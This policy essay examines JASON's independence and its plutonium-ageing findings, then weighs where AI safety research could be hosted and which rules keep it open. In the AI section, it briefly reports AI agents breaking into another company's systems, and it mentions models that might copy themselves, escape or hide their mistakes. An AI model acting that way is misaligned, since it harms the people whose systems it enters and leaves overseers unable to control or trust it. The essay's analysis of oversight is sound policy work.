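In late 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. DARPA supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and passed on the money from other agencies. JASON refused because it judged that the three did not meet its standards, so DARPA cancelled JASON's $1.5 million contract. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), DARPA complained that the group had too many physicists and had not adapted to the end of the Cold War.

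There was something in the complaint, since half the members were still physicists in 2011. But it does not explain why DARPA insisted on these three people, and several members thought it wanted some control over the group's agenda. Representative Rush Holt made a similar argument in a letter that AIP reproduced, warning that members chosen by the Pentagon would compromise JASON's objectivity. In May 2002 a more senior Pentagon office took over with a $3.3 million contract, as Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported. (JASON's chairman at the time was Steven Koonin, whose later talk on climate at Livermore angered Ben Santer.)

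The Pentagon tried again to end the relationship in 2019 by letting the contract expire on 31 March. According to Inside Defense, it said this made "economic sense" because the studies had cost about $35 million over five years. Nobody has shown that a particular finding provoked the decision. The Federation of American Scientists saw the decision as part of a wider retreat from outside advice, since the Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee.

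This time the weapons agency, NNSA, kept JASON working by giving MITRE a short contract for three studies, on cyber security, high-altitude nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium pits, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* puts the contract's value at $5 million. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that Congress then ordered the Pentagon to restore the old arrangement under a different office. The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021, so the House added $3 million for overheads.

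MITRE was the only bidder for the five-year contract that followed. HigherGov lists a ceiling of about $47 million, and agencies had used 98% of it by March 2026. That is roughly $9 million a year, compared with $7 million before 2019, so demand for the studies had not collapsed.

The contract's ordering period ended on 27 August 2026. In May, the Pentagon had begun looking for a new organisation to manage JASON. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), only federally funded and university-affiliated research centres could apply, because the work had to be unbiased. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new contract, so it is unclear whether agencies can still order studies. JASON may be finishing work ordered before the deadline.

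### What JASON found about old plutonium

Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium in a weapon's pit, though some of the damage repairs itself. If the damage makes the weapon's first stage release too little energy, the second stage fails completely. NNSA therefore wants to know how long pits last, because a short lifetime would mean building new ones soon, at great expense.

In 2006 JASON found that most types of primary would last at least 100 years, which the Federation of American Scientists (2006) said weakened the case for new weapons. NNSA publicised the finding in a press release dated one day after the report, according to a list in the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* (2026). JASON also reviewed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design, and called for more experiments and independent review, as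 Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily. Finkbeiner credits JASON with helping to stop that warhead, which the government had abandoned by 2009.

JASON's next answer suited NNSA better. A Senate committee had asked for a full study of plutonium ageing, but this was too much work for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter in November 2019. JASON reported no impending problem with the stockpile but said that the laboratories had given research on ageing too little priority. It also urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", because new facilities would take years to build and some pits would be 80 years old by then. When NNSA (2020) sent the letter to the Senate, it agreed with the findings and described its plan to make at least 80 pits a year.

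NNSA had adopted that plan in 2018, so JASON's letter supported an existing policy. The timing is also awkward, because JASON depended on NNSA for its survival when it wrote the letter. One of the two questions put to JASON began "In addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", wording that presented the most expensive decision as already made. Mello had complained about this weakness in 1995.

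Even so, the letter is poor evidence that NNSA paid for the conclusion it wanted. It criticised work at NNSA's own laboratories, and its argument about construction times makes sense regardless of who funded it. JASON's next study, conducted when the Pentagon again held the contract, also supported the ability to make pits, though more cautiously.

Congress ordered JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) in its spending law for fiscal year 2024. The study, finished in March, found that the plutonium was "aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on the weapons' current performance. JASON recommended having production capabilities that "may be needed" if aging caused problems later, and expected better estimates by 2030.

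NNSA at first blacked out every word of the findings, although the summary is marked unclassified, and again cited the exemption for internal deliberations. In July, the Union of Concerned Scientists published the redacted pages in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) and asked whether the agency was suppressing science that contradicted its programme. According to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026), NNSA released the full summary on 7 August but kept the main report secret.

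The delay alone proves little, because the summary came out 135 days after the date on the study and NNSA had also taken 135 days to send the Senate the friendlier 2019 letter. The redactions are harder to justify, because NNSA had published a similar summary in 2006 and the two pages contain no weapon designs. If NNSA made the redactions to protect the pit programme, it let that programme limit its openness. JASON reached its conclusion freely, but outsiders saw it only because two campaign groups kept asking.

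The government has not slowed its plans for pit production in response. Liang reports that officials were confident earlier in 2026 that Los Alamos could produce 100 pits by 2028, and *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) describes a push to accelerate production dramatically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the pits are really for new warheads. If so, NNSA has a reason to make them that JASON's finding does not affect. But the group also reads the study as finding that ageing poses no risk to existing weapons, which goes too far because JASON's reassurance was about present performance.

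### What self-selection protects

Choosing its own members seems to have protected JASON's conclusions. Agencies can shape the panels they appoint. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) accused the first Trump administration of putting political allies on the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon advisory panel. Law360's *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law* describes a lawsuit alleging that officials filled a committee on the future of warfare with contractors and people who shared their views. By contrast, in 2002 DARPA could end JASON's contract but could not place its own candidates in the group. JASON's members could also refuse without risking their livelihoods, because they were tenured professors who could earn far more as consultants to industry.

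JASON chooses its own members, but it doesn't control whether the government keeps hiring it. It survived in 2002 because a more senior office wanted to keep it, and in 2019 because NNSA and Congress did. Having many customers gave it little protection because they all paid through one contract. An agency can therefore silence the group, at least for a few months, by letting the contract lapse, but Congress complained about both attempts and neither lasted.

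An agency can easily avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Officials told Finkbeiner that they go to JASON only when they really want the answer, so its record of blunt reports probably makes the agencies look more tolerant of criticism than they are. Congress can order studies that agencies don't request, as it did for plutonium. But the law left NNSA in charge of the document, so Congress could not make the agency publish the summary promptly.

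Secrecy also limits how far anyone can check JASON. Its members see themselves as a substitute for peer review in fields where only a small, closed group of government scientists can read the work. But outside scientists cannot review JASON's own classified reasoning. The formal findings and recommendation of the 2019 letter are in a secret appendix, and the public can read only two pages of the 2026 study. JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its advice, so even its members may not know how often agencies ignore it.

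### Could a similar panel check AI safety work?

JASON advised the Pentagon on AI in a publicly available 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, which reviewed the field and its military uses. The report described AI as "jolted" since 2010 by the unforeseen successes of neural networks (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). But according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON called fears of a threat to humanity "uninformed" and considered human-like AI a small part of what mattered to the Pentagon.

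JASON's 2017 dismissal of the danger from AI now looks mistaken. By 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and staff at Los Alamos were writing about how to contain an AI outside human control. There is no sign that the Pentagon pressed JASON to play down the danger. Independent advisers can be wrong, and JASON was answering a question about the Pentagon's needs, with dangers to the public only a small part of it.

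A cleared panel would be most useful for work that has to be secret. For Anthropic's nuclear classifier, a few independent physicists and computer scientists could read NNSA's unpublished list of warning signs, try their own prompts and report whether the test was sound. They might also determine whether Claude withheld nuclear secrets or had none to reveal. The plutonium summary suggests that two sentences can tell the public something important without revealing secret details of a weapon.

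Outside reviews of AI models would have trouble keeping up with new releases. The 2006 finding on pits was still useful twenty years later, but the full study that Congress ordered in 2024 took about two years, and by then a developer would have replaced the model under review several times. Finding members would also be harder, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them or hope to. A panel that chose its own members could therefore be independent of the government and still have conflicts of interest.

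JASON also avoids policy and doubts that it can do useful social science, so a panel with the same habits would not ask whether officials should use a model for surveillance.

A civilian agency could sponsor the panel instead. The National Science Foundation, for example, commissioned JASON to study research security, and JASON advised leaving most fundamental research unrestricted, according to COSSA's *New JASON Report Advocates for Project-by-Project Approach to Sensitive Research Security*. A civilian sponsor would own the panel's report and have less reason to hide criticism of NNSA, though it would still need NNSA's permission to publish anything classified. For experiments on models with public weights, a cleared panel would add little because any competent university group could repeat the work and publish its findings.

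## Would an Office of Science laboratory be a more independent host?

Most AI safety experiments involve no secrets, so a laboratory without a weapons mission could host them. The Department of Energy has ten such laboratories under its Office of Science. Two of them, Argonne near Chicago and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, run open computers not far behind Livermore's in speed. A safety group there would no longer work mainly with warhead designers. But it would still need a sponsor, and security agencies pay for research at these laboratories too.

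### How the two kinds of laboratory differ

| | Office of Science laboratories | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | The department's basic research office | NNSA's weapons programmes |
| Weapons funding as a share of the department's money, 2026 | About 1% at Argonne | About 84% at Los Alamos |
| Foreign researchers | Allowed on site after vetting | Allowed after vetting, but with a general ban on citizens of four countries |
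| Review before publication | Required | Required, with more secrets nearby |
| Largest computers | Frontier and Aurora, open to outsiders | El Capitan, classified |

There seem to be no public figures for how much of each laboratory's work is classified. Weapons funding is only a rough guide, because some of it pays for open science and intelligence agencies fund classified work from other budgets.

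Access for foreigners matters in AI because many researchers in the field at American universities are Chinese citizens. Every laboratory vets foreign visitors. At the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman said the CHIPS and Science Act had also required the department to adopt new research security rules. At the weapons laboratories, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also generally bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas unless officials grant a waiver. A Chinese doctoral student might therefore spend a summer at Argonne but probably not at Livermore.

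Weapons laboratories and Office of Science laboratories both check papers for classified, export-controlled and patentable material before releasing them. Few authors at Argonne, an Office of Science laboratory, work with weapons information, which should make review quicker and authors less nervous about it. However, no public figures compare the delays at the two kinds of laboratory.

The civilian laboratories have a weaker budget. The administration's request for 2027 would raise the department's funding for the three weapons laboratories by 27%, from $11.0 billion to $13.9 billion, and cut the Office of Science from about $8.4 billion to about $7.3 billion. AI is a partial exception. According to the think tank IFP, the administration also asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, though the House signalled that it would not provide the money. Last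 year's budget law gave $150 million to civilian AI for science and $115 million to NNSA's AI work.

### Winning time on an open supercomputer

INCITE, the department's main competition for time on Frontier and Aurora, takes applications once a year. It is open to researchers at universities, companies, governments and laboratories worldwide, according to Granted, a directory of research funding. Panels of outside scientists judge the importance of each proposal, and staff at the computing centres check that the applicants' software can use such a large machine. Winners receive node-hours instead of money. A node-hour is one hour's use of one of the computer's several thousand nodes. Users who publish their results pay nothing.

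Foreign teams can win time on Office of Science supercomputers. INCITE (2026) awarded 1.3 million node-hours on Argonne's Aurora to a group led by the Sorbonne in Paris. The group is training an AI model to help find drugs that act on RNA.

An AI safety experiment would fit within a normal award of computing time on Frontier. Frontier's nodes have as much processor memory as Tuolumne's, so the imagined Livermore scientist would again need 64 of them. Running them continuously for a year would take 64 × 8,760, or about 560,000 node-hours. Granted gives the usual range for awards as 500,000 to more than a million.

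The reviewers might still turn her down, because INCITE is meant for work that no smaller machine could do, and 64 nodes is less than 1% of Frontier. She would have a better case if she needed thousands of nodes at once, for example to train several large models that differ only in whether their training data describe how developers test for deception. She might also have to adapt her software, since most AI researchers write for Nvidia's processors, while Frontier uses AMD's and Aurora uses Intel's.

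Open users have a legal protection that Venado's users lacked. A 2004 law, the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, requires the department to give American researchers access to its leadership computers through competitive merit review. The law would make it much harder for the department to justify moving Frontier to a classified network.

A sample of fifteen awards for 2026 contains no AI safety projects. The sample consists of the first eleven projects in INCITE's alphabetical list and four from an announcement by OLCF (2026), Oak Ridge's computing centre. At least four of the fifteen build or use AI models, for work on drugs, geothermal wells, fusion plasmas and new materials. The rest of the list could easily include a safety project. Without the rejected proposals, we also can't tell whether reviewers dislike safety projects or safety researchers seldom apply.

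Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models* describes six more projects, all of which train or test AI models for science. Some of their computing time came from the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation. The pilot's first call, in 2024, was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and it offered time on Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer, among other machines. So an Office of Science laboratory was willing to provide computing time for safety work when another agency asked for it.

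### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the centre uses a tool called Lantern to study adversarial attacks, such as changing a few pixels in a photograph so that a model mistakes a truck for a bird. A second tool, Photon, is meant to evaluate large numbers of models on the laboratory's supercomputers. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said that people need months to do such an assessment, while an agency may want to deploy a model within a month.

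Begoli also gave a reason for the work that any interpretability researcher would accept: "We still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions". But GovCIO Media & Research names the partners as the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA. These agencies want to know whether an enemy could fool a model they intend to use, and have less reason to ask whether they should use it.

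The weapons laboratories' public work puts much the same emphasis on attackers. Since Oak Ridge does not design warheads, its emphasis more likely comes from its customers. CAISER was a security centre from the start, so it is not an example of safety research shifting toward security, but it does suggest that a safety group at Oak Ridge would find security work the easiest to fund. Such a group could also use Photon, which tests hundreds of models for resistance to attack, to test them for deception if somebody wrote the tests and paid to run them.

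### The proposal from Argonne

In September 2023 Rick Stevens, who led computing research at Argonne, told a Senate committee that the country needed fundamental research on alignment, which means making AI systems act on human values and intentions. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* quotes him as saying, "We don't know how to do it." He also wanted the laboratories to test existing models at scale. By his count there were more than 100 large language models in China and more than 1,000 in the United States, far too many to check by hand, so the laboratories would have to use supercomputers and other AI systems.

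This was an unusually clear case for public alignment research at a civilian laboratory, but Stevens did not propose separating it from weapons work. A month earlier, he had said that only the department and NNSA together could develop AI with a strong focus on "science, energy, and national security" (Taylor, 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*). He was one of the main organisers of the 200-page plan behind this pitch, which suggested, among many other uses of AI, using AI-generated designs as a starting point for new nuclear weapons. Stevens thought the programme could be several times as large as the department's $1.8 billion project to build its biggest computers. He also said the department was probably the wrong body to lead on monitoring and regulating AI.

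The Biden administration developed the idea into Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which had safe and trustworthy models as one of its four parts. IFP reports that FASST never got beyond planning. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes it as the anchor for AI work at the three weapons laboratories, so parts of it may have survived there.

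Lack of money explains some of this. In 2023 Congress had capped spending, and the head of the department's computing advisory committee said that only an emergency appropriation could pay for something so large. But the Genesis Mission later spent more than $600 million, mostly from existing budgets, on other AI work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year. Some may involve AI safety, although the mission's published challenges do not include it. Photon is a partial successor to Stevens's plan for testing at scale, but the department does not seem to have set up a public programme for the alignment research he called for.

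### How firm is the boundary?

Some Office of Science laboratories do a lot of security work. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, has spent decades developing ways to detect nuclear explosions and smuggled nuclear material, partly for NNSA. Oak Ridge developed alongside Y-12, the plant that makes uranium parts for weapons, and still has classified programmes. An AI safety group at Pacific Northwest might have more colleagues with clearances than one at Berkeley, although both would answer to the same civilian office.

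Scientists at the weapons laboratories also use the civilian computers. Tim Frolov of Livermore received 500,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Argonne's Polaris for 2026 to study how tungsten breaks, which matters to fusion reactor designers. His team includes researchers from Stanford and from Bochum in Germany, and expects to publish in leading journals, according to INCITE's summary. Mitchell Wood of Sandia received 1.5 million node-hours across three machines to study radiation-tolerant alloys.

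A safety group could therefore have its staff at Livermore and its experiments at Oak Ridge. If Livermore needed Tuolumne for classified work, the group would keep its computing time. A programme manager would also find it harder to take over the experiments, since the time would belong to a project that outside reviewers had approved. But the researchers' salaries would still depend on Livermore's sponsors.

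The Genesis Mission is bringing the two kinds of laboratory closer together. The Department of Energy describes one team that prepares civilian and NNSA data for shared use and another that connects both sides' research facilities in an "American Science and Security Platform". This could give outsiders better tools and more collaborators, but also subject them to more checks. CSIS warns that every new partner gives hackers another way in, and that a thief looking for commercial AI secrets might seem to be spying on nuclear systems. It recommends rigorous approval and identity checks for anyone seeking laboratory data through the planned science cloud.

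Access checks are sensible for data that could help a bomb-maker. But a student who only wants to examine a public model at Argonne might face the same checks because the platform also holds that data. If so, a security mission would have made civilian research less open, even though the research never moved to a weapons laboratory.

Private money could weaken Argonne's independence in a different way. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory wants a computing centre with 100,000 AI processors, financed largely by private investors and with Nvidia as the main partner. The centre would be big enough for almost any safety experiment. But investors will want paying customers, so the amount of computing time set aside for free, peer-reviewed research would matter more to a safety group than the number of processors.

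### Universities

Universities are arguably the freest to choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they lack large computers. Schmidt Sciences, a charity that funds research, states in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models and that academics are underused.

Shared facilities can help. In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to build a service that runs large public models and lets researchers elsewhere examine their internal workings. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces a £27 million fund, led by the British government's AI institute, for research on keeping AI systems under human control. That is at most £450,000 per project on average, enough to pay a small team for a couple of years but not to train a frontier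 model. Still, the fund shows that a government can pay for alignment research directly, without assigning the work to a national laboratory.

### What companies withhold

AI companies have the models, the computers and many of the best researchers, and they decide what outsiders see. In 2026 METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the company gave it "unprecedented access", including figures on training, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

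Readers can see those conclusions but not most of the best evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Removing it protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for doing so, because a method that doubles the pace of AI research would help careless competitors too.

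To give its readers some protection, METR had negotiated permission to share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence matters all the more because another expert might have read it differently. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

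Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on its behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), replying the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, since the committee does not develop AI, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

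Not every outside review loses evidence to redaction. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redactions were important to its conclusions apart from those it marks. Three reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be natural for companies to redact more when they let reviewers see more.

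A company can also refuse a review altogether. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing in September 2026. Any outside host has this problem, and Frontier's thousands of nodes are no use for studying a commercial model if the developer won't provide the weights.

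### Which work belongs where

| Safety work | Best host | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and deception tests on public models | University | Free choice of questions, and others can repeat the work |
| The same work on the largest public models, or on many at once | Office of Science laboratory | Open computers and outside peer review |
| Tests of unreleased commercial models | The developer, with outside evaluators | The weights stay where they are, but the evaluators need a right to publish |
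| Experiments on models that might try to copy themselves or escape | Any host with an isolated computer | The work needs isolation but no security clearance |
| Tests of what a model knows about weapons design | Weapons laboratory | The questions and answers can be Restricted Data |
| Checks on models that NNSA uses for weapons work | Weapons laboratory | The inputs and outputs are often secret |

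Only the last two need a classified nuclear site. Cyber tests that use secret software flaws also need a classified site, but the NSA already has such sites. Isolation and classification are easy to confuse because a weapons laboratory offers both, but a university can also isolate a computer by disconnecting it from every network and locking the room, and it can then publish the results.

An independent host is hardest to find for research on NNSA's own models, because the staff best able to check them work for laboratories that the agency pays to use them. Outsiders could do some of the checking. Venado runs reasoning models from OpenAI, so a university team could test the commercial versions for signs that they hide their mistakes. But the team would miss any changes that came from giving the models weapons data or connecting them to the laboratories' own codes.

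## Which rules could keep safety research open and independent?

Checks on NNSA's own models will probably stay at the weapons laboratories, and other safety groups may work there to use the computers. Sponsors could write protections into the agreements before the work starts. Most of the useful rules already exist in parts of government, often in a weak form, but each addresses only some of the ways research could shift toward national-security missions. For example, a rule ensuring that every paper is published wouldn't help if a group had stopped asking awkward questions.

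### The 1985 directive on open research

The main federal rule on openness is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan signed in September 1985. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Officials who want to control such research for security reasons must classify it. If they don't, they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute allows it.

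The directive protects openness by leaving officials no option between classifying research and letting it be published. An official who is uneasy about a paper on AI deception can't withhold it just by calling it sensitive. Someone with the authority to classify the paper would have to do so, under rules that limit what counts as a secret.

The directive is still in force. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a 2010 memo by Ashton Carter, then a Pentagon under secretary, repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's client advice, describes the directive as under pressure from fears that China exploits open American research. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026),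 published in August, calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. Neither measure requires classifying research, but both give officials more chances to object to it.

A group that accepts limits on publication can also lose foreign colleagues. Mayer Brown explains that export controls on technology with both civil and military uses don't apply to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, even if they work with Chinese citizens. Researchers generally lose this exemption if they accept restrictions for commercial or security reasons. If a safety group gave its sponsor a veto over publication, it might need a licence before showing some of its methods to a foreign student.

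The directive has gaps. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned at the time that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since it allows restrictions under the Atomic Energy Act. The definition of fundamental research could also cause trouble for AI, because it depends on what scientists "ordinarily" publish, and AI companies now keep much of their best safety evidence private. The definition also excludes "product utilization", so an official could argue that a study of a model the government already uses isn't fundamental research. A president can also replace the directive without asking Congress.

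### A deadline for security review

NSDD-189 limits the reasons for holding back a paper but not the time a reviewer can take. A sponsor could add a rule that the group publishes everything after, say, 45 days unless a named official has classified particular passages and given written reasons. This would mainly protect openness, but it would also give findings some protection because an official could no longer suppress an unwelcome result by doing nothing.

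Many university contracts give a corporate sponsor a month or two to look for patentable ideas before researchers may publish. The Human Genome Project's Bermuda principles went further toward openness by requiring labs to release DNA sequences within a day.

The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, sets no deadline for the review before publication. It requires laboratories to make research results public "immediately", but defines that word as "as soon as practicable following publication", allowing for the programme's workflow. The requirement therefore applies only after a paper is published.

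The same order adds a step for sensitive subjects, which the department and its laboratories list in a table called the Science and Technology Risk Matrix. The 2025 revision of the matrix gave priority to machine learning and AI (Department of Energy, 2026). Before publishing completed research on a restricted topic, a laboratory must notify both the office that paid for the work and the office that oversees the laboratory. NNSA oversees Livermore, so if a study of AI deception there fell under a restricted topic, NNSA would hear about it before the public did, whoever had paid. The order doesn't require NNSA's permission to publish, but a scientist whose next grant depends on NNSA may find it hard to ignore a request to wait.

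A deadline can also fail if reviewers restart the review period with every revision or reject whatever they had no time to read. It can't override the Atomic Energy Act either, so it would work best for experiments that involve no weapons information.

### What the scientific integrity policy forbids

On paper, the Department of Energy's scientists have strong protection for their findings. *DOE Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025) covers everyone at the department's 17 national laboratories, including the contractors' staff, as well as NNSA's federal employees and political appointees. It lets scientists publish their results, discuss them with journalists and give personal opinions on policy. Nobody may ask a researcher to alter a finding, and the department promises not to use classification to suppress results. Researchers may also check any press release that relies substantially on their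 work, which might have helped with the Los Alamos biology study.

This policy took effect in July 2025, when the department replaced its January 2024 version with the text it had approved in January 2017 (Department of Energy, 2025). The department's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order approved on 5 August 2026, repeats the main prohibitions and makes them binding.

Enforcement is much weaker. The order says staff must have "access to a process" for resolving concerns but does not describe the process. The energy secretary must appoint a scientific integrity official, whose only stated duty is to give advice or help the parties talk. The order sets no deadline for an answer and creates no independent investigator. Under the policy, the official works in the deputy secretary's office, so a scientist who thought the department's leaders were suppressing a finding would have to complain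 to someone who works for them.

It is also unclear how much of the order applies to a scientist at Livermore. It covers contractors' staff only "where specified", and its one-paragraph section for contractors requires them to follow the policy but doesn't mention the process for disputes. NNSA's administrator can also still set separate policies for the agency, which could be stricter or looser, unless the secretary objects.

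An integrity policy also cannot make officials listen to scientists. Five days after approving its policy, the Energy Department published the climate report that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ordered. E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* describes objections from the department's own reviewers, one of whom called the report's criticism of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". That pressure was political and did not come from the weapons mission.

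A few additions would make the policy more useful without requiring anyone to reveal secrets. Complaints could go to an investigator outside the department's chain of command, who would have 30 days to answer in writing. The department could also publish the number of complaints and their outcomes each year.

### Separate money and guaranteed computing time

Congress could protect the safety group's research agenda by giving the group its own line in a civilian budget and having a second civilian agency pay part of the cost. The budget line would specify what the group studies, so a manager couldn't quietly move the money to warhead models. The second agency would send its own reviewers and own a share of the results. The National Institutes of Health was such a partner in the Human Genome Project, but the industry agreements of the 1990s had none.

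A co-sponsor offers less protection if it shares the weapons agency's goals. The White House strategy calls on each relevant agency to reform its research "to better support national security missions" and to let its strongest researchers spend part of their time on national-security innovation. A civilian sponsor that followed this advice could pull the group towards security work without any help from NNSA. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the research questions into law, though it could also cut the budget line entirely.

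The group would need a similar promise of computing time. A written agreement could guarantee it a minimum number of hours each year for the length of the project, on a machine at an Office of Science laboratory, so that a move like Venado's would not stop the experiments. The existing competition for time on Frontier and Aurora provides much of this protection, but its yearly calls don't suit a group that has hired people for five years. The agreement should also require a current machine, because otherwise the promise could be met with a computer too old to run the models in question.

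### What Livermore's open campus changed

Outsiders can more easily see and join work at an unclassified site. Livermore and Sandia already have one, the Livermore Valley Open Campus, which covers 110 acres beside their guarded sites. The laboratories sought permission for the campus in 2009 and got it the next year, according to the Pleasanton Weekly. They began with a centre for working with industry on supercomputing, and in 2020 added a manufacturing laboratory that more than 20 companies and universities have used.

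The biggest change was that laboratory scientists could meet outsiders more easily. Before the campus, a foreign visitor could wait weeks for permission to enter, so scientists sometimes held the meeting in a coffee shop. Nobody needs a clearance on the campus. In 2023 it hosted more than 620 events and meetings, and the laboratories issued 1,540 guest passes there, about 280 of them to people who weren't American citizens.

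The campus didn't change who sets the agenda. It is partly an NNSA project, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) gives the campus's purpose as science and engineering "to enhance our national security". Two more buildings are in development, one for research on biological threats and the other for turning prototypes into products in energy, materials, fusion and defence. The campus had a security purpose from the beginning, so this isn't a case of bending toward one. An AI safety group there would get easier visits and an unclassified computer, but Livermore would still review its papers and its managers would still answer to NNSA.

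An open site can also become less open if the government restricts who may work there, even if its boundary stays the same. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 eleven Republican senators, worried about theft of AI secrets, urged the energy secretary to expel thousands of Chinese nationals from the department's laboratories. Espionage is a real danger at a laboratory that designs weapons, but a general ban would also keep Chinese students from experimenting on models that people in China can already download.

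### Keeping copies elsewhere

Keeping copies elsewhere protects results that already exist. When Livermore's climate archive closed, researchers could still use its data because other laboratories had copied it. A safety group could protect its code, test questions and model outputs in a similar way, by depositing copies every month at a university and with a partner abroad.

The department already has part of this system. Its August order on research results requires a permanent repository and requires every funded project to have a plan for sharing data. The plan should explain how others could check the results, even if the team can't release the data. But the order doesn't count drafts, preliminary analyses or research proposals as scientific information, so a finding that never gets past the draft stage would leave nothing in the repository. The department also controls the repository,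 which is a reason to keep another copy outside the department.

Some material, such as a tool for removing a model's safeguards, shouldn't go into a public archive. The outside university could store it securely and release it only to approved researchers. That would guard against loss and let others test the method, but the university would have to protect the material from theft.

### A board that chooses its own members

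An outside scientific board could review both the agenda and the findings. It would rank the programme's questions each year to check whether the agenda had bent toward national-security missions. It would read the rejected papers as well as the published ones, and it could publish its opinion without the laboratory's approval. JASON's history suggests that letting the board choose its own members would help keep it honest, but that it would also need several years of funding in advance.

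In February 2026, the Department of Energy announced the chair and members of a single advisory committee for its Office of Science (*Energy Department Announces Members of the Office of Science Advisory Committee*, 2026). The members may give excellent advice, but the department appoints them and can replace them when their terms end.

A board that could order a paper's release would conflict with current policy. Under the White House strategy, advisory boards should give advice and not impose "even de facto" requirements. A fair argument for this limit is that an unelected group shouldn't be able to overrule an official responsible for secrets. Giving the board a right to disagree publicly would probably be enough to make an official reconsider withholding a paper. The board would still need full disclosure from the laboratory and enough AI experts with no stake in the companies.

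### Outside assessors for classified tests

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes giving classified tests of commercial models to federally funded research centres that already do classified computer work for defence agencies. The four candidates are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA helps to set the secret threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and then decides which models meet it.

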